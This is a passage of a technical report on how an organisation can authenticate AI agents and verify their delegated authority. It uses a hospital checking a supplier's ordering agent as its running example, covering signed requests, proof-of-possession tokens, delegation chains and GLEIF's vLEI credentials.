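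Some systems do take the key's location from the message, because they are meant for parties that have had no prior contact. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft for the IETF, describes one such system, called Web Bot Auth. The agent's request includes the web address where its operator publishes its public keys, and the receiving site fetches them. The address is an unverified claim until the site finds a key there that matches the signature.

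This lets a stranger choose what the site's software fetches. An attacker could name an address inside the hospital's network and make its server contact a machine that outsiders cannot reach. Meunier and Major advise sites to refuse internal addresses and to limit the size of the reply, the number of keys in it and the time spent waiting for it.

Stored keys can let a fraudster pose as the supplier. Suppose the fraudster publishes a key at their own address and sends a request that truthfully gives that address, so the hospital stores the key. The fraudster's next request uses the same key but gives the supplier's address. If the software searches its store by the key's fingerprint alone, it finds the key, the signature matches, and the log shows a visit from the supplier. The supplier can't detect this, because the hospital never contacts the supplier's address. The draft therefore requires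 sites to look up each key together with the address it came from. Likewise, a hospital that uses a registry has to check that the key is in the entry for MED-0417, not just somewhere in the registry.

### Testing possession

Up to this point, nothing shows that the supplier's agent sent the message. A credential is not secret. The agent shows it to every hospital it deals with, and anyone who sees it can copy it. So the hospital replies with a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before (engineers call it a nonce). The agent signs the challenge together with some details of the request:

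| Signed field | Value | Attack it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 71C8, followed by 60 more characters | sending an answer recorded last week |
| Recipient | the hospital's stock system | passing off an answer meant for somebody else |
| Action | book a delivery | turning a request to read into a booking |
| Digest of the order | E20B, followed by 60 more characters | changing 40 boxes to 4,000 |
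| Time | 9.04 a.m., valid for 60 seconds | holding the answer back and using it later |

The recipient field lets the hospital reject an answer that the agent meant for someone else. Suppose that MED-0417 also supplies a small clinic, and an attacker controls the clinic's computer. When the agent connects to the clinic, the attacker contacts the hospital in the agent's name, receives the hospital's challenge and presents it to the agent as the clinic's. The agent signs it, and the attacker forwards the answer to the hospital. If the answer names the clinic as its recipient, the hospital can reject it instead of admitting the attacker.

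A challenge requires an extra exchange of messages. To avoid this, the agent can sign the current time and an expiry time, and the hospital can accept the message if it arrives between the two. But anyone who copies the message can send it again before it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours, which is generous. Their draft allows a signature that covers only the name of the site and the address of the keys, and not the action, the page or the order. They warn that such a signature works for any request to the same site until it expires. Someone who found one in a log at 9 a.m. could book deliveries with it until the next morning. The agent may sign more fields, and a hospital that accepts bookings this way should require this.

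The hospital can also have the agent include a random number in each message and refuse any number it has seen before. All of the hospital's servers must then share one list, and check and record each number in a single operation. Otherwise an attacker can send the same message to two servers at once and both will accept it. Sharing a list is probably not worth the trouble for reading stock levels, where a repeated request does little harm. A repeated booking brings a second lorry of gloves, so bookings justify a fresh challenge.

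If the software cannot finish the check, for example because the registry is offline, the draft advises sites to record the result as "unverified" rather than "verified" or "invalid". Under the draft, if the operator's key directory responds but no longer contains the key, the operator has withdrawn it and the site should stop accepting it. If the directory doesn't respond, the site can't tell whether the key has been withdrawn and should keep its stored copy for as long as that copy is valid. Otherwise a brief outage would lock out every agent in the directory. If a booking is unverified, the hospital could hold the order until a member of staff phones the supplier.

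### From a valid credential to a decision

The credential has now passed every technical test, but the hospital hasn't agreed to anything. It still needs evidence that the supplier gave this job to this agent, which depends on how the supplier recorded its delegation. It also has rules of its own. The final permission consists of the actions that appear on all three lists:

access granted = actions requested ∩ actions in the credential ∩ actions the hospital allows

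The £1,800 delivery is below both the credential's limit of £5,000 and the hospital's limit of £2,000, so it goes through. A £3,000 delivery would be within the credential's limit but over the hospital's, so it would go to the stock manager.

The hospital then issues an access token, a short-lived string that the agent presents with its next requests instead of repeating the whole check. The token should name the system that may accept it. Without that field, the agent could try its stock token on the pharmacy's system, which might trust the same token service.

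The token also extends access past the signature's expiry. If an agent exchanges a signature valid for 60 seconds for a token valid for 15 minutes, it gets 15 minutes of access. Meunier and Major point this out and would tie the token to the signature's lifetime and scope. The longer period is easier to accept if only the agent can use the token, but most tokens work for anyone who obtains them.

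### Tokens that work for whoever holds them

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. An API key works the same way and usually stays valid for much longer, so a request sent with MED-0417's key could come from another of the supplier's programs or from a former employee.

According to NIST's August post, bearer tokens can at least limit what they permit, whereas API keys tend to open a whole service, but neither includes proof of possession. That gap becomes riskier as agents carry these credentials between networks and tools. Weak arrangements are common. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

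A sender-constrained token works only for the holder of a particular private key. One method is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an IETF standard published in 2023 as RFC 9449. (An RFC is a document in the numbered series that includes the IETF's finished standards.) In the hospital's case it would work like this:

1. The agent asks for a token and signs the request with its private key.
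2. The hospital puts the fingerprint of the matching public key, 9F3A, into the token and signs the token.
3. With every later request, the agent sends the token and a new signed note. The note contains the action, the address, the time, a unique number and a digest of the token.
4. The stock system checks the note's signature and confirms that the key's fingerprint matches the one in the token.

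An attacker who copies the token from a log cannot produce the note for a new request. If the attacker copies the note too, they can repeat only that one request, and only if the stock system neither remembers the unique number nor considers the note too old. DPoP doesn't help if the attacker controls the machine where the agent runs, because they can then use the private key too. So NIST describes DPoP as a remedy for many kinds of token theft, but not all. The post recommended draft guidelines on token management, which NIST (2026) published in final form on 15 September.

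### Three ways to prove possession

The hospital's challenge has to be in a format that the supplier's software also supports. The three main candidates differ in what the agent signs.

In mutual TLS, the agent proves that it holds its key while the connection is being set up. TLS is the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. Normally only the website presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching key. In mutual TLS the agent does so too, by signing a record of the messages that set up the connection. The record is different every time, so an attacker can't reuse the signature on another connection. Everything that then arrives over the connection comes from the key's holder, so the agent doesn't have to sign each request.

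This method is mature and a good choice for a supplier and a hospital that exchange messages all day. Otsuka and colleagues rated only SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work as ready for production among the standards they assessed, and SPIFFE can issue certificates for this kind of connection. However, many organisations put a proxy, a server that filters incoming traffic, in front of their systems. The TLS connection ends at the proxy, so the stock system behind it receives only the proxy's statement that the agent presented a certificate.

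Signed web requests put the proof into the message, so it can pass through a proxy. The general format, HTTP Message Signatures, is a published standard, RFC 9421. Web Bot Auth is a set of rules for using it with automated visitors. Each request has three extra headers (labelled lines at the top of a web message):

| Header | Contents for MED-0417 |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | the address where the supplier publishes the agent's keys |
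| Signature-Input | the list of signed fields; time created; time of expiry; fingerprint of the key; the tag "web-bot-auth" |
| Signature | the signature itself |

If the proxy changes any of the signed fields, the signature will no longer match. Because the signature is separate from the connection, someone who steals it can send it over a different one. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, wrote to the IETF's HTTP working group that the method "may be insufficient for the security of the use case". Patton and a colleague, Jonathan Hoyland, proposed an extra signed field that ties the signature to the TLS connection. This would prevent a stolen signature from working on another connection, but it would also give up some of the method's main advantage, since a proxy opens a new connection to the system behind it. The September 2026 draft doesn't require the field.

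According to the draft, a valid Web Bot Auth signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. The hospital also needs to know who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless and whether anyone authorised the request, none of which the signature shows. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would add lists of key directories and a standard card describing each agent.

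Verifiable credentials, the richest of the three formats, are digital statements that an issuer signs and the holder presents. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) defines the format. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind built for agents. Each agent gets a decentralised identifier, which is a name its owner creates without asking a central office, and a public document on a blockchain lists the agent's keys. The agent uses one key pair for everyday signing, and the owner keeps a second for changing the document, so a thief who steals the everyday key can't lock the owner out.

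The verifier sends the agent a random number, and the agent returns it in a signed bundle with its credentials. The verifier fetches the agent's public key from the blockchain and checks the bundle's signature and the number. It then checks that each credential comes from an issuer on its trusted list, has a valid issuer signature, is about this agent, and hasn't expired. The sequence doesn't include a check of the credential's status, so the hospital would have to add one. The system still depends on the list of trusted issuers, although Xu and colleagues call it "trustless".

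As in NANDA's design, the advantage for the hospital is that each fact has a separate issuer. A sample credential in *AgentDID* gives an agent's score on a test of planning and tool use (0.785 out of 1), the version of the test, and a link to the full report.

| | Mutual TLS | Signed web requests | Verifiable credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent signs | the set-up of the connection | chosen parts of each request | a challenge, together with its credentials |
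| What the hospital learns | the name in a certificate | the web address that publishes the key | whatever facts the issuers have signed |
| Survives a proxy | no | yes, if the proxy leaves the signed fields alone | yes |
| Status | published standard; part of TLS 1.3 (RFC 8446, 2018) | RFC 9421 is published; Web Bot Auth is still a draft | W3C standard; version 2.0 dates from May 2025 |

Web Bot Auth is the least settled. The Meunier and Major draft is an official IETF working group document intended to become a standard, but it may still change. The current version is dated 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027.

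The hospital could combine these methods, asking for verifiable credentials when the supplier first enrols the agent and using mutual TLS or signed requests for daily traffic.

### How long the check takes

The arithmetic is fast, and most of the delay comes from fetching keys and documents. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) reports that 1,200 credential checks on a prototype took an average of 58.6 milliseconds, with a median of 34.5. One check in 20 took more than 196 milliseconds. Verification alone took about 7 milliseconds when the agent acted directly and 51 when the authority had passed through three delegations, because each delegation adds a signature to verify.

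*Secure and Trustful Cross-domain Communication with Decentralized Identifiers in 5G and Beyond* (2025) compares two programs that send messages using decentralised identifiers. The first looked up the other party's document once and kept it, and its messages took 44 milliseconds on average. The second program's messages took 158 milliseconds, of which roughly 116 were spent looking up documents (84% of its packing time and 94% of its unpacking time). These are averages of only ten runs, and the programs differed in other ways too, but the gap is large.

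Blockchains are even slower. Xu and colleagues report delays in the range of seconds on an Ethereum test network, and fees below one US dollar. A hospital ordering gloves can wait a few seconds, but a busy website can't wait that long for every visitor, so it has to store keys and accept that some will be slightly out of date.

### Key directories in use: Visa and Cloudflare

Like the hospital, online shops need to tell legitimate agents from impostors, in this case shopping agents acting for real customers from fraudsters' bots. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help them do this. An approved agent signs its requests, which state whether it wants product details or wants to buy. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes the shop's main task as rebuilding the text that the agent signed and checking the signature with the agent's public key.

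Shops can leave this to Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain how Cloudflare checks agents for Visa and for Mastercard's similar Agent Pay. Each card network hosts a directory of the public keys of its registered agents. For each request, Cloudflare's software goes through seven checks:

1. Confirm that the signature headers are there.
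2. Read the key's identifier, and fetch the key from the directory unless a copy is already in store.
3. Confirm that the current time is between the signature's creation and expiry.
4. Confirm that nobody has recently used the same random number.
5. Check the tag, which is "agent-browser-auth" for browsing and "agent-payer-auth" for paying.
6. Rebuild the signed text from the request.
7. Verify the signature.

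The quick comparisons come first, so the software can discard many bad requests before it does any cryptography. The post's sample signature is valid for an hour and covers the site and the page, but it carries the general tag "web-bot-auth", so it would fail the fifth check as described. Unlike the hospital's procedure, this one has no separate issuer's signature. Visa approves the agents and publishes their keys, so the shop relies on it as both issuer and registry.

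VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* quotes a Visa executive who calls the system "no-code functionality" for shops, although some may have to connect to Visa's developer service. A shop that uses it learns that Visa has approved the agent. Visa says a request that passes the check comes from a trustworthy source, but the signature alone can't show this, because it depends on how carefully Visa approves agents.

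Cloudflare also keeps a directory of its own, with published conditions for getting in. It started a category of "signed agents" in 2025. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defined them as agents that individual users direct, whose hosting platform signs their requests and which follow Cloudflare's policy. On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare merged the category into its older list of verified bots. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the operator applies through an online form, and an agent has to meet two conditions:

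- It identifies itself honestly, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of internet addresses with a stable program name, or a matching entry in the internet's naming system.
- It does not abuse its access. It respects the instructions that websites publish for bots, keeps its request rate reasonable, and has no record of attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences.

Cloudflare gives a reason when it rejects an application. It can also remove an agent later, for example if an attacker takes over its internet addresses, if its operator leaves security flaws unpatched, or if its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose.

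These tests are sensible for a visitor to a website, but the hospital would learn little from them about a trading partner. Browsing politely doesn't show that an agent can count boxes, and neither condition requires the operator to prove its legal name. A listing also doesn't show that the agent holds a private key, because an operator can qualify with a list of internet addresses.

One of Cloudflare's labels that would be useful to the hospital distinguishes a "direct" agent, which has a single operator, from an "intermediary", which many different people can use. Cloudflare warns that a site may trust the company behind an intermediary without trusting everyone who gives it instructions. If the supplier rents its agent from a software company that serves a hundred other firms, and they all sign with the same key, the hospital cannot tell from the signature which firm sent the order.

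Since July, large customers have been able to search the directory, BotBase, which Cloudflare's *More visibility into bot traffic with BotBase and Attribution Business Insights* (2026) describes as covering all known bots and agents. As at the hospital, a listing doesn't guarantee entry, because identifying an agent is separate from deciding whether to admit it. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that from 15 September, sites new to the service would by default block user-directed agents on pages with advertisements, because advertisers want humans to see their ads. Site owners can change the setting.

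More than 20% of web domains are behind Cloudflare, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*, so many sites could check signatures without building anything themselves. Signing seems much less common among agents. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents to test sites between January and May 2026 and mention signature headers for only one, ChatGPT Agent. The sample is small and other agents may have started signing since, but a site that admitted only signed agents last spring would have turned away most of the agents in the study.

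### Replacing keys and algorithms

All of these methods depend on nobody being able to forge a signature, and an algorithm that is safe today may not stay safe. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private keys of RSA and other common signature schemes. In August 2024 NIST published its first three post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist such machines, two of them for signatures. Someone could also find a mathematical weakness that ordinary computers could exploit, perhaps with little warning.

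The hospital can't know when an algorithm will be broken. If one is, an attacker might be able to calculate a private key from the public one, as anyone who factors 33 can do in the toy example of RSA. A registry publishes public keys, so it would give the attacker a list of targets. With that private key, the attacker could answer the hospital's challenge correctly. The credential's status would still be "active", because nobody would have broken into the supplier's systems and the supplier would have nothing to report. If the trade association's key used the same algorithm, the attacker could also write new credentials with any limits they liked. The issuer's and registry's keys are therefore the most urgent to replace.

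Changing a leaked key is the easier problem. The operator publishes a new key alongside the old one, switches the agent over and then removes the old one. The agent keeps its history through this change only if its identifier is separate from the key. MED-0417, for example, keeps both its identifier and its 14 months of history. In Web Bot Auth, the identifier is the address of the key directory. If a site identifies an agent only by its key's fingerprint, an agent with a new key looks like a new agent, and the site can't link it to its earlier record.

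Removal is not instant, because sites keep copies. The sample directory in the draft by Meunier and Major allows them to do so for 86,400 seconds, or one day, and the draft has no way to warn them sooner. (Faster methods of withdrawal exist, with costs of their own.)

If an algorithm fails, replacing a key with another of the same kind doesn't help. Every operator, issuer and registry has to move to a different algorithm, and every relying organisation needs software that supports it. This is much easier if the registry labels each key with its algorithm and an agent can have two keys of different kinds at once. The hospital should take the algorithm from the registry entry, because if its software uses whatever algorithm the message specifies, an attacker may be able to choose a weaker one. The draft restricts keys to algorithms on a public list maintained by the internet's numbering authority,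 so a new algorithm can be added without rewriting the whole protocol.

If the hospital accepted both algorithms forever, an attacker who can forge old signatures could keep using them. The hospital needs a date after which it refuses old signatures, and suppliers need to know that date well in advance. Old records are also vulnerable, because if the supplier disputes a delivery from last year, the hospital's proof is a signature that anyone might now be able to forge. The hospital could prepare by having a third party sign and date its logs with a newer algorithm while the old one is still secure.

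Changing signature algorithms also poses practical problems. An Ed25519 signature, the kind used in Cloudflare's seven checks, is 64 bytes, while the smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of the US post-quantum standards, is 2,420 bytes. Older proxies and devices may reject requests with such large headers, and some equipment may not accept new algorithms at all. The easiest way to find out would be for the hospital and the supplier to pick a quiet week, give MED-0417 a second key with a different algorithm, and see which systems stop working.

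## Proving on whose authority the agent acts

By the fifth step of the hospital's check, MED-0417 has shown that it holds the private key for its registry entry. Its request names Example Medical Supplies Ltd as the company it acts for, but nothing shows that anyone at the company wanted this delivery booked. The hospital needs evidence from the company, which is the agent's principal, and whether any exists depends on how the company gave the agent its authority.

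### Borrowed passwords

The quickest way to give an agent authority is to give it a password. For example, Maya, a clerk at the supplier, might paste her password for the hospital's supplier web portal into the agent's settings. When the agent logs in, the hospital's system will record the login as Maya's.

When an agent logs in as Maya, it has her rights and the hospital can't tell the two apart. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard from January 2020. Impersonation can be limited, for example with a token that works only once, but the hospital still sees only Maya. In delegation, the agent logs in under its own identity and shows that Maya has granted it some of her rights.

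If somebody orders 4,000 boxes of gloves instead of 40, the hospital can't tell whether Maya or the agent did it. It also can't block the agent without blocking Maya. The agent can do everything Maya can do on the portal, which might include changing the bank account the hospital pays.

According to NIST's August 2026 post, this kind of credential sharing has quickly become common, with both personal and company passwords. The post warns of gaps in accountability, particularly in finance and health, where organisations need non-repudiation, meaning evidence that stops someone from later denying what they did. An agent that runs under an employee's account on their own computer creates the same problem.

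Some agents use people's logins for sensitive work. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) cites reports from its contributors that private equity firms have AI assistants that log in as partners to read documents about planned acquisitions, and that agents at some insurance companies decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The response adds that sharing a login with an agent also makes stolen accounts harder to detect, because detection software assumes that each login is used by one person with steady habits.

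NIST considers consumer agents the harder case. The hospital can forbid password sharing in its contract with the supplier, but an online shop has no comparable control over its customers. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST says the work is in its early phases. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy, which seems right.

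### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is already a common way to delegate access to software without sharing a password. For example, a traveller can let a calendar service read flight times from an airline. The traveller logs in at the airline and approves the request, and the airline's authorisation server gives the calendar service an access token for that purpose.

Otsuka and colleagues identify two assumptions in OAuth's design that agents break: that a person is present to give consent, and that authority passes only once, from the user to one program that contacts one server. An agent breaks both if it works while the user is asleep and hands part of the job to a helper.

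Token exchange, the subject of the 2020 standard, lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next step:

1. The program sends the authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the party it acts for, and an actor token, which identifies the party that will act.
2. The server checks the tokens and decides whether its policy allows the exchange.
3. The server returns a new token. In the standard's own example, it works at a single address and expires after one minute.

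The new token can contain both identities. For the hospital's request, its main fields would be:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| sub (the principal) | Example Medical Supplies Ltd |
| act (the agent) | MED-0417 |
| audience | the hospital's stock system |
| scope | read stock levels, book deliveries |
| expiry | 9.20 a.m. |

The actor token is optional, and the authorisation server decides whether to include both identities in the token it issues. A hospital that wants proof of delegation should therefore refuse any token without the "act" field. The hospital also has to trust the authorisation server, because the server's signature is the hospital's only evidence that the supplier agreed.

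### A grant that the principal signs

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, would have the principal sign the grant personally. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that handles logins. A service called an OpenID provider confirms who the user is. (The "Sign in with Google" button works this way.) The user logs in to the provider, registers the agent there and signs a delegation token. The agent then has three tokens to show:

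| Token | What it contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | who the user is | the OpenID provider |
| Agent-ID token | the agent's identifier, and optionally its abilities, limits and links to other systems | the design names no signer; the agent's owner controls its keys and the provider keeps its registration |
| Delegation token | references to the other two tokens, what the agent may do, and when the permission ends | the user |

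The references can be digests of the other tokens. If a thief copied Maya's delegation token and presented it with a different agent's ID, the digests wouldn't match. The delegation token can also include a summary of the agent's goal, an address where the hospital can check for cancellation, and another where it can record what the agent did.

This is better evidence than a server's statement that Maya agreed, but Maya must have a signing key and keep it secure. It also shows only that Maya authorised the agent, so the hospital still doesn't know whether she, as a clerk, may commit the supplier to anything.

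Ordinary software cannot enforce a limit like "Book whatever the hospital needs." It can easily enforce a list of product codes, but such a list is tedious to write. South and colleagues suggest that a language model turn the plain sentence into a list, which the user then corrects and approves. The user would have to read the list, and the paper acknowledges that people tire of doing so.

The same design can use verifiable credentials instead of OpenID tokens. The agent could then prove its authority without depending on a single provider, and reveal only the facts the hospital needs. However, OpenID already has well-tested software for renewing and cancelling tokens, and developers would have to recreate it for credentials. South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to be most practical.

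### Authority may only shrink

The rule that *InterSAGE* applies to helpers' cards, that a helper may never have more permissions than its parent, holds for delegation in general. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, recommends that permissions narrow each time one agent delegates to another, and forbids them to exceed what the delegator may actually do. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, has the same rule and requires systems to check the whole chain, not just the last grant. For a chain of grants, the hospital's formula becomes:

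effective permission = first grant ∩ second grant ∩ … ∩ last grant ∩ the relying organisation's policy

The sample registry entry doesn't allow MED-0417 to use helpers with hospitals, so this example assumes that the supplier has had the entry changed. The supplier sells a large range of gloves, syringes and dressings, and each product line has its own code.

| Step | Product lines |
|---|---|
| The supplier grants MED-0417 | 40 |
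| The hospital's contract with the supplier allows | 25, all among the 40 |
| MED-0417 may therefore read | 25 |
| MED-0417 passes to a helper | 10 of its 40 |
| Of those 10, the contract covers | 7 |
| The helper may therefore read | 7 |

The helper can't read the other three lines at this hospital, although both the supplier and MED-0417 allow it to. The hospital has to compare the lists themselves, because software that took the smallest of the three numbers would let the helper read all 10 lines. If the contract had included none of the 10, the helper shouldn't have been able to read any of them.

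Later changes work the same way. If the hospital removes two of the seven lines from the contract, the helper can read only the other five from its next request on, without a new grant. If the hospital adds surgical masks and MED-0417 adds them to the helper's list, the helper still can't read them, because the supplier never gave MED-0417 access to masks.

The smallest limit on each booking applies. If the supplier allows £5,000, the hospital £2,000 and MED-0417 £1,000, the helper may book up to £1,000 at a time.

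Daily totals are harder to check. Say MED-0417 may book £5,000 a day and gives each of five helpers a limit of £2,000 a day. Every helper has less authority than MED-0417, so each grant passes the test, but together they could book £10,000 a day unless somebody keeps a running total. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from GLEIF, the foundation behind the global register of legal entities, separates the text of a mandate, which stays fixed, from its state, which includes how much of a limit the agent has already used. A card company can check the available balance before each payment, but on open payment systems no single company has the equivalent information about an agent's authority. Similarly, the hospital can add up its own bookings but not those at the supplier's other hospitals, so the supplier has to keep the total.

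Software must also keep chains separate. The helper might have seven lines from this supplier and 12 from a competitor. If it could use both grants in one request, it would have more authority than either company gave it, and it might reveal one company's orders to the other. The OpenID Foundation calls this privilege accumulation and gives the example of an agent that can impersonate two others, one with access to email and the other to financial systems.

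Its response also describes an agent that serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions, and finds that current frameworks cannot express whose permissions apply. Limiting the agent to the permissions all twelve share is the safest option, but adding one new employee with few permissions could then make it nearly useless to everyone else.

### When no company sees the whole chain

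The intersection is easy to calculate when the hospital has every list, but often it won't. For example, the supplier might hire a software company to run its ordering agent. That agent might then send a request to arrange a delivery to a haulier's agent, which contacts the hospital.

| Company | What it knows first-hand | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | what it allowed the software company to do | what the software company passed on |
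| Software company | the supplier's grant and its own grant to the haulier | what the haulier's agent did at the hospital |
| Haulier | the software company's grant | that the supplier agreed |
| Hospital | the haulier's signature and its own contract with the supplier | everything in between |

The OpenID Foundation warns that the last service in a chain like this may see only that "Agent D" is making a request. The hospital then can't tell whether the supplier authorized 40 product lines, four or none. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard lets every server in such a chain trace the authority to the person who first gave it.

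*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a common format for recording delegation in tokens. In its example, Alice authorises an agent to book a business trip. Her employer's server issues a token with Alice as the principal and the agent as the actor. The travel company replaces it with its own token, and when an internal booking tool takes over, the tool becomes the current actor. Alice remains the principal throughout, and the token can keep the earlier actors in a nested list.

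That would at least give the hospital a list of names, but the draft warns that a company that reissues a token doesn't necessarily authenticate the earlier actors listed in it. An attacker who took over the haulier's server could put a genuine signature on a false history. Names can also be ambiguous, because two companies may each have an agent called "agent-7". The draft therefore pairs each name with the organisation or naming system it belongs to, and doesn't let software assume that similar names refer to the same agent.

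McGuinness leaves companies to decide which agents may act for whom. When tokens cross company boundaries, the companies need either an agreement between each pair or a shared set of rules.

Alternatively, the agent could present every original grant, each with its own signature. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), from a company that builds credential software, recommends credentials whose authority traces back to a person or organisation with legal responsibility. The hospital could then check each signature itself and compare the lists. But it would need a trustworthy key for every signer and would learn which subcontractors the supplier uses, which the supplier may prefer to keep private.

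The hospital might also limit how many times authority can be passed on, but this works only if it can see every link in the chain of delegation. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a maximum length for chains that an organisation controls. For chains with outside agents, it asks organisations at least to limit the scope and lifetime of any authority they delegate. Short lifetimes are especially useful because, under the token exchange standard, cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that servers issued in exchange for it.

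### GLEIF's chain from the register to the agent

Even a complete chain has to start with someone who has authority to represent the supplier. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of unique codes for companies and other organisations, called Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs), which banks and regulators already use. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a set of signed credentials built on that code. GLEIF's 2026 paper proposes extending these credentials to agents.

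| Who receives the credential | Who signs it | What it states | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accredited issuer | GLEIF | the issuer has qualified to issue vLEIs | available |
| A company | the accredited issuer | the company's verified legal identity | available |
| An officer of the company | the accredited issuer, after the company's representatives authorise it | this person holds this official role | available |
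| An agent | the officer | what the agent may do, for how much, with whom and until when | proposed |

The officer's credential gets the most scrutiny. GLEIF's *Trust Assurance Framework* (2026) sets requirements for how both the company's authorised representatives and the accredited issuer check the officer's identity. It has separate provisions for companies with only one employee.

The paper calls the last credential an Agent Mandate Credential. In its example, a chief financial officer authorises a treasury agent to move money between currencies, up to a set amount and for a set period. The agent sends the payment company its mandate and the officer's and company's credentials. The payment company verifies each link, confirms nobody has cancelled the mandate, and checks the payment is within the limits.

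The hospital could check the supplier's agent the same way. The supplier's operations director would sign a mandate for MED-0417 to read 40 product lines and book deliveries of up to £5,000 at 12 named hospitals until 31 March 2027. The hospital would start with GLEIF's key, which it already trusts, then verify the issuer, the company, the director and the agent in turn. It would not need a prior agreement with the supplier's software company.

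The agent would have its own identifier, created under the director's and linked to the signed history of the director's keys. This ties the agent to a particular person, so if the director resigns and the company cancels the role credential, a hospital that checks every link will refuse the agent until a successor signs a new mandate.

### What the chain proves

If every signature is valid and nobody has cancelled a link, the hospital knows which legal entity stands behind the agent, which officer authorised it, and within what limits. This answers the question that Maya's signature left open. In *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, Kech (2026), GLEIF's chief executive, similarly argues that a key in a device can prove which agent is running there, but not that the agent represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam. The vLEI would identify the importer, but the four credentials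 in the table don't include a licence, so the hospital would have to check the licence separately.

A role credential also doesn't necessarily show its holder's spending limit. An operations director, for example, may need the board's approval for contracts above £100,000. The chain doesn't show what software is running either, which GLEIF lists as an open problem, along with whether a court would treat an advance authorisation as enough human involvement.

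The paper argues that, for now, businesses can use an agent safely if they know who controls it and what it may do, without first settling what an agent is. This approach is sensible for deciding who pays for a mistaken delivery, because it avoids questions about updated models and changing prompts. It doesn't help the hospital decide whether last month's test results still apply. GLEIF has an interest in the paper's conclusion because it oversees the system the paper builds on.

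GLEIF estimates that checking four credentials takes about a millisecond if the verifier already has recent copies of the keys and cancellation records, and several seconds if it has to fetch them all. For the roughly 28 million everyday consumer purchases a day that the paper considers, one server could handle the checks using saved copies, but fetching the records every time would take thousands of servers. The hospital receives far fewer requests, so it can fetch fresh records for every booking.

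### Who can obtain it, and who uses it

A company must first have an LEI, as more than 3.4 million legal entities do. It then applies to an accredited issuer for the company credential, followed by credentials for its officers. Each issuer sets its own fees, according to GLEIF's *Get a vLEI*. GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) provides a grace period for companies that have to change issuers. The system is for organisations, so it does little for a shopper whose agent uses a borrowed password.

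The credentials for companies and officers have gone beyond the design stage, though none of the following examples was a deployment of AI agents. The International Organization for Standardization has added the vLEI to its LEI standard, according to Identity Week's *ISO standardises GLEIF's digital organisational identity*. The European Banking Authority ran a vLEI pilot in 2024 and 2025, and NordLEI's *Global vLEI requalified as QVI under new identity* names NordLEI's sister company as the pilot's only issuer. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports that banks and financial technology firms have also tested a prototype for sharing financial data across borders.

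There is no sign that anyone uses the full chain for agents in production. GLEIF's paper leaves the exact fields of the Agent Mandate Credential undefined, and payment companies have no standard interface for checking one. The paper also leaves open whether an agent may issue a mandate to a helper agent or an officer must sign each one. Its proposed pilot for supplier payments excludes chains of several agents, so it would not cover the example of the seven product lines.

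The closest thing to a working example is Agent-Anchor, a hackathon entry that lets customers check which company a voice or chat agent belongs to. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) calls it "a prototype, not a deployed product". *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026), a draft submitted on 30 October, would link an agent protocol to both identifiers.

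The hospital can get some of the same assurance by hand. It could ask for a letter, signed by one of the supplier's directors, that lists the fingerprint 9F3A, the 40 product lines, the £5,000 limit and an end date. It should then ring the director to confirm the letter, using a phone number that didn't come from the letter or the agent. This would be far too slow for thousands of agents, but it takes about ten minutes for one glove supplier.

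## Who runs the registry, and why others should believe it

The call to the director works because the hospital already does business with the supplier and can find its number. A registry replaces the call with an entry that someone else wrote. The hospital no longer has to judge every agent, but it has to judge the registry's operator by what it checks before listing an agent, who pays it, and who covers the loss when an entry is wrong.

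### Five kinds of operator

| Operator | What it checks before listing | Who pays | Who is liable for a false entry | How it could abuse the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital itself | whatever it likes, for example a contract and a phone call | the hospital | the hospital bears the loss unless it can claim from the supplier | an employee lists a friend's agent, or the hospital demands a discount in return for a listing |
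| A company that sells certificates or listings | anything from control of a web domain to company papers | usually the party that wants the listing | the company, within the limits of its own terms | it waves paying customers through, or delists a competitor |
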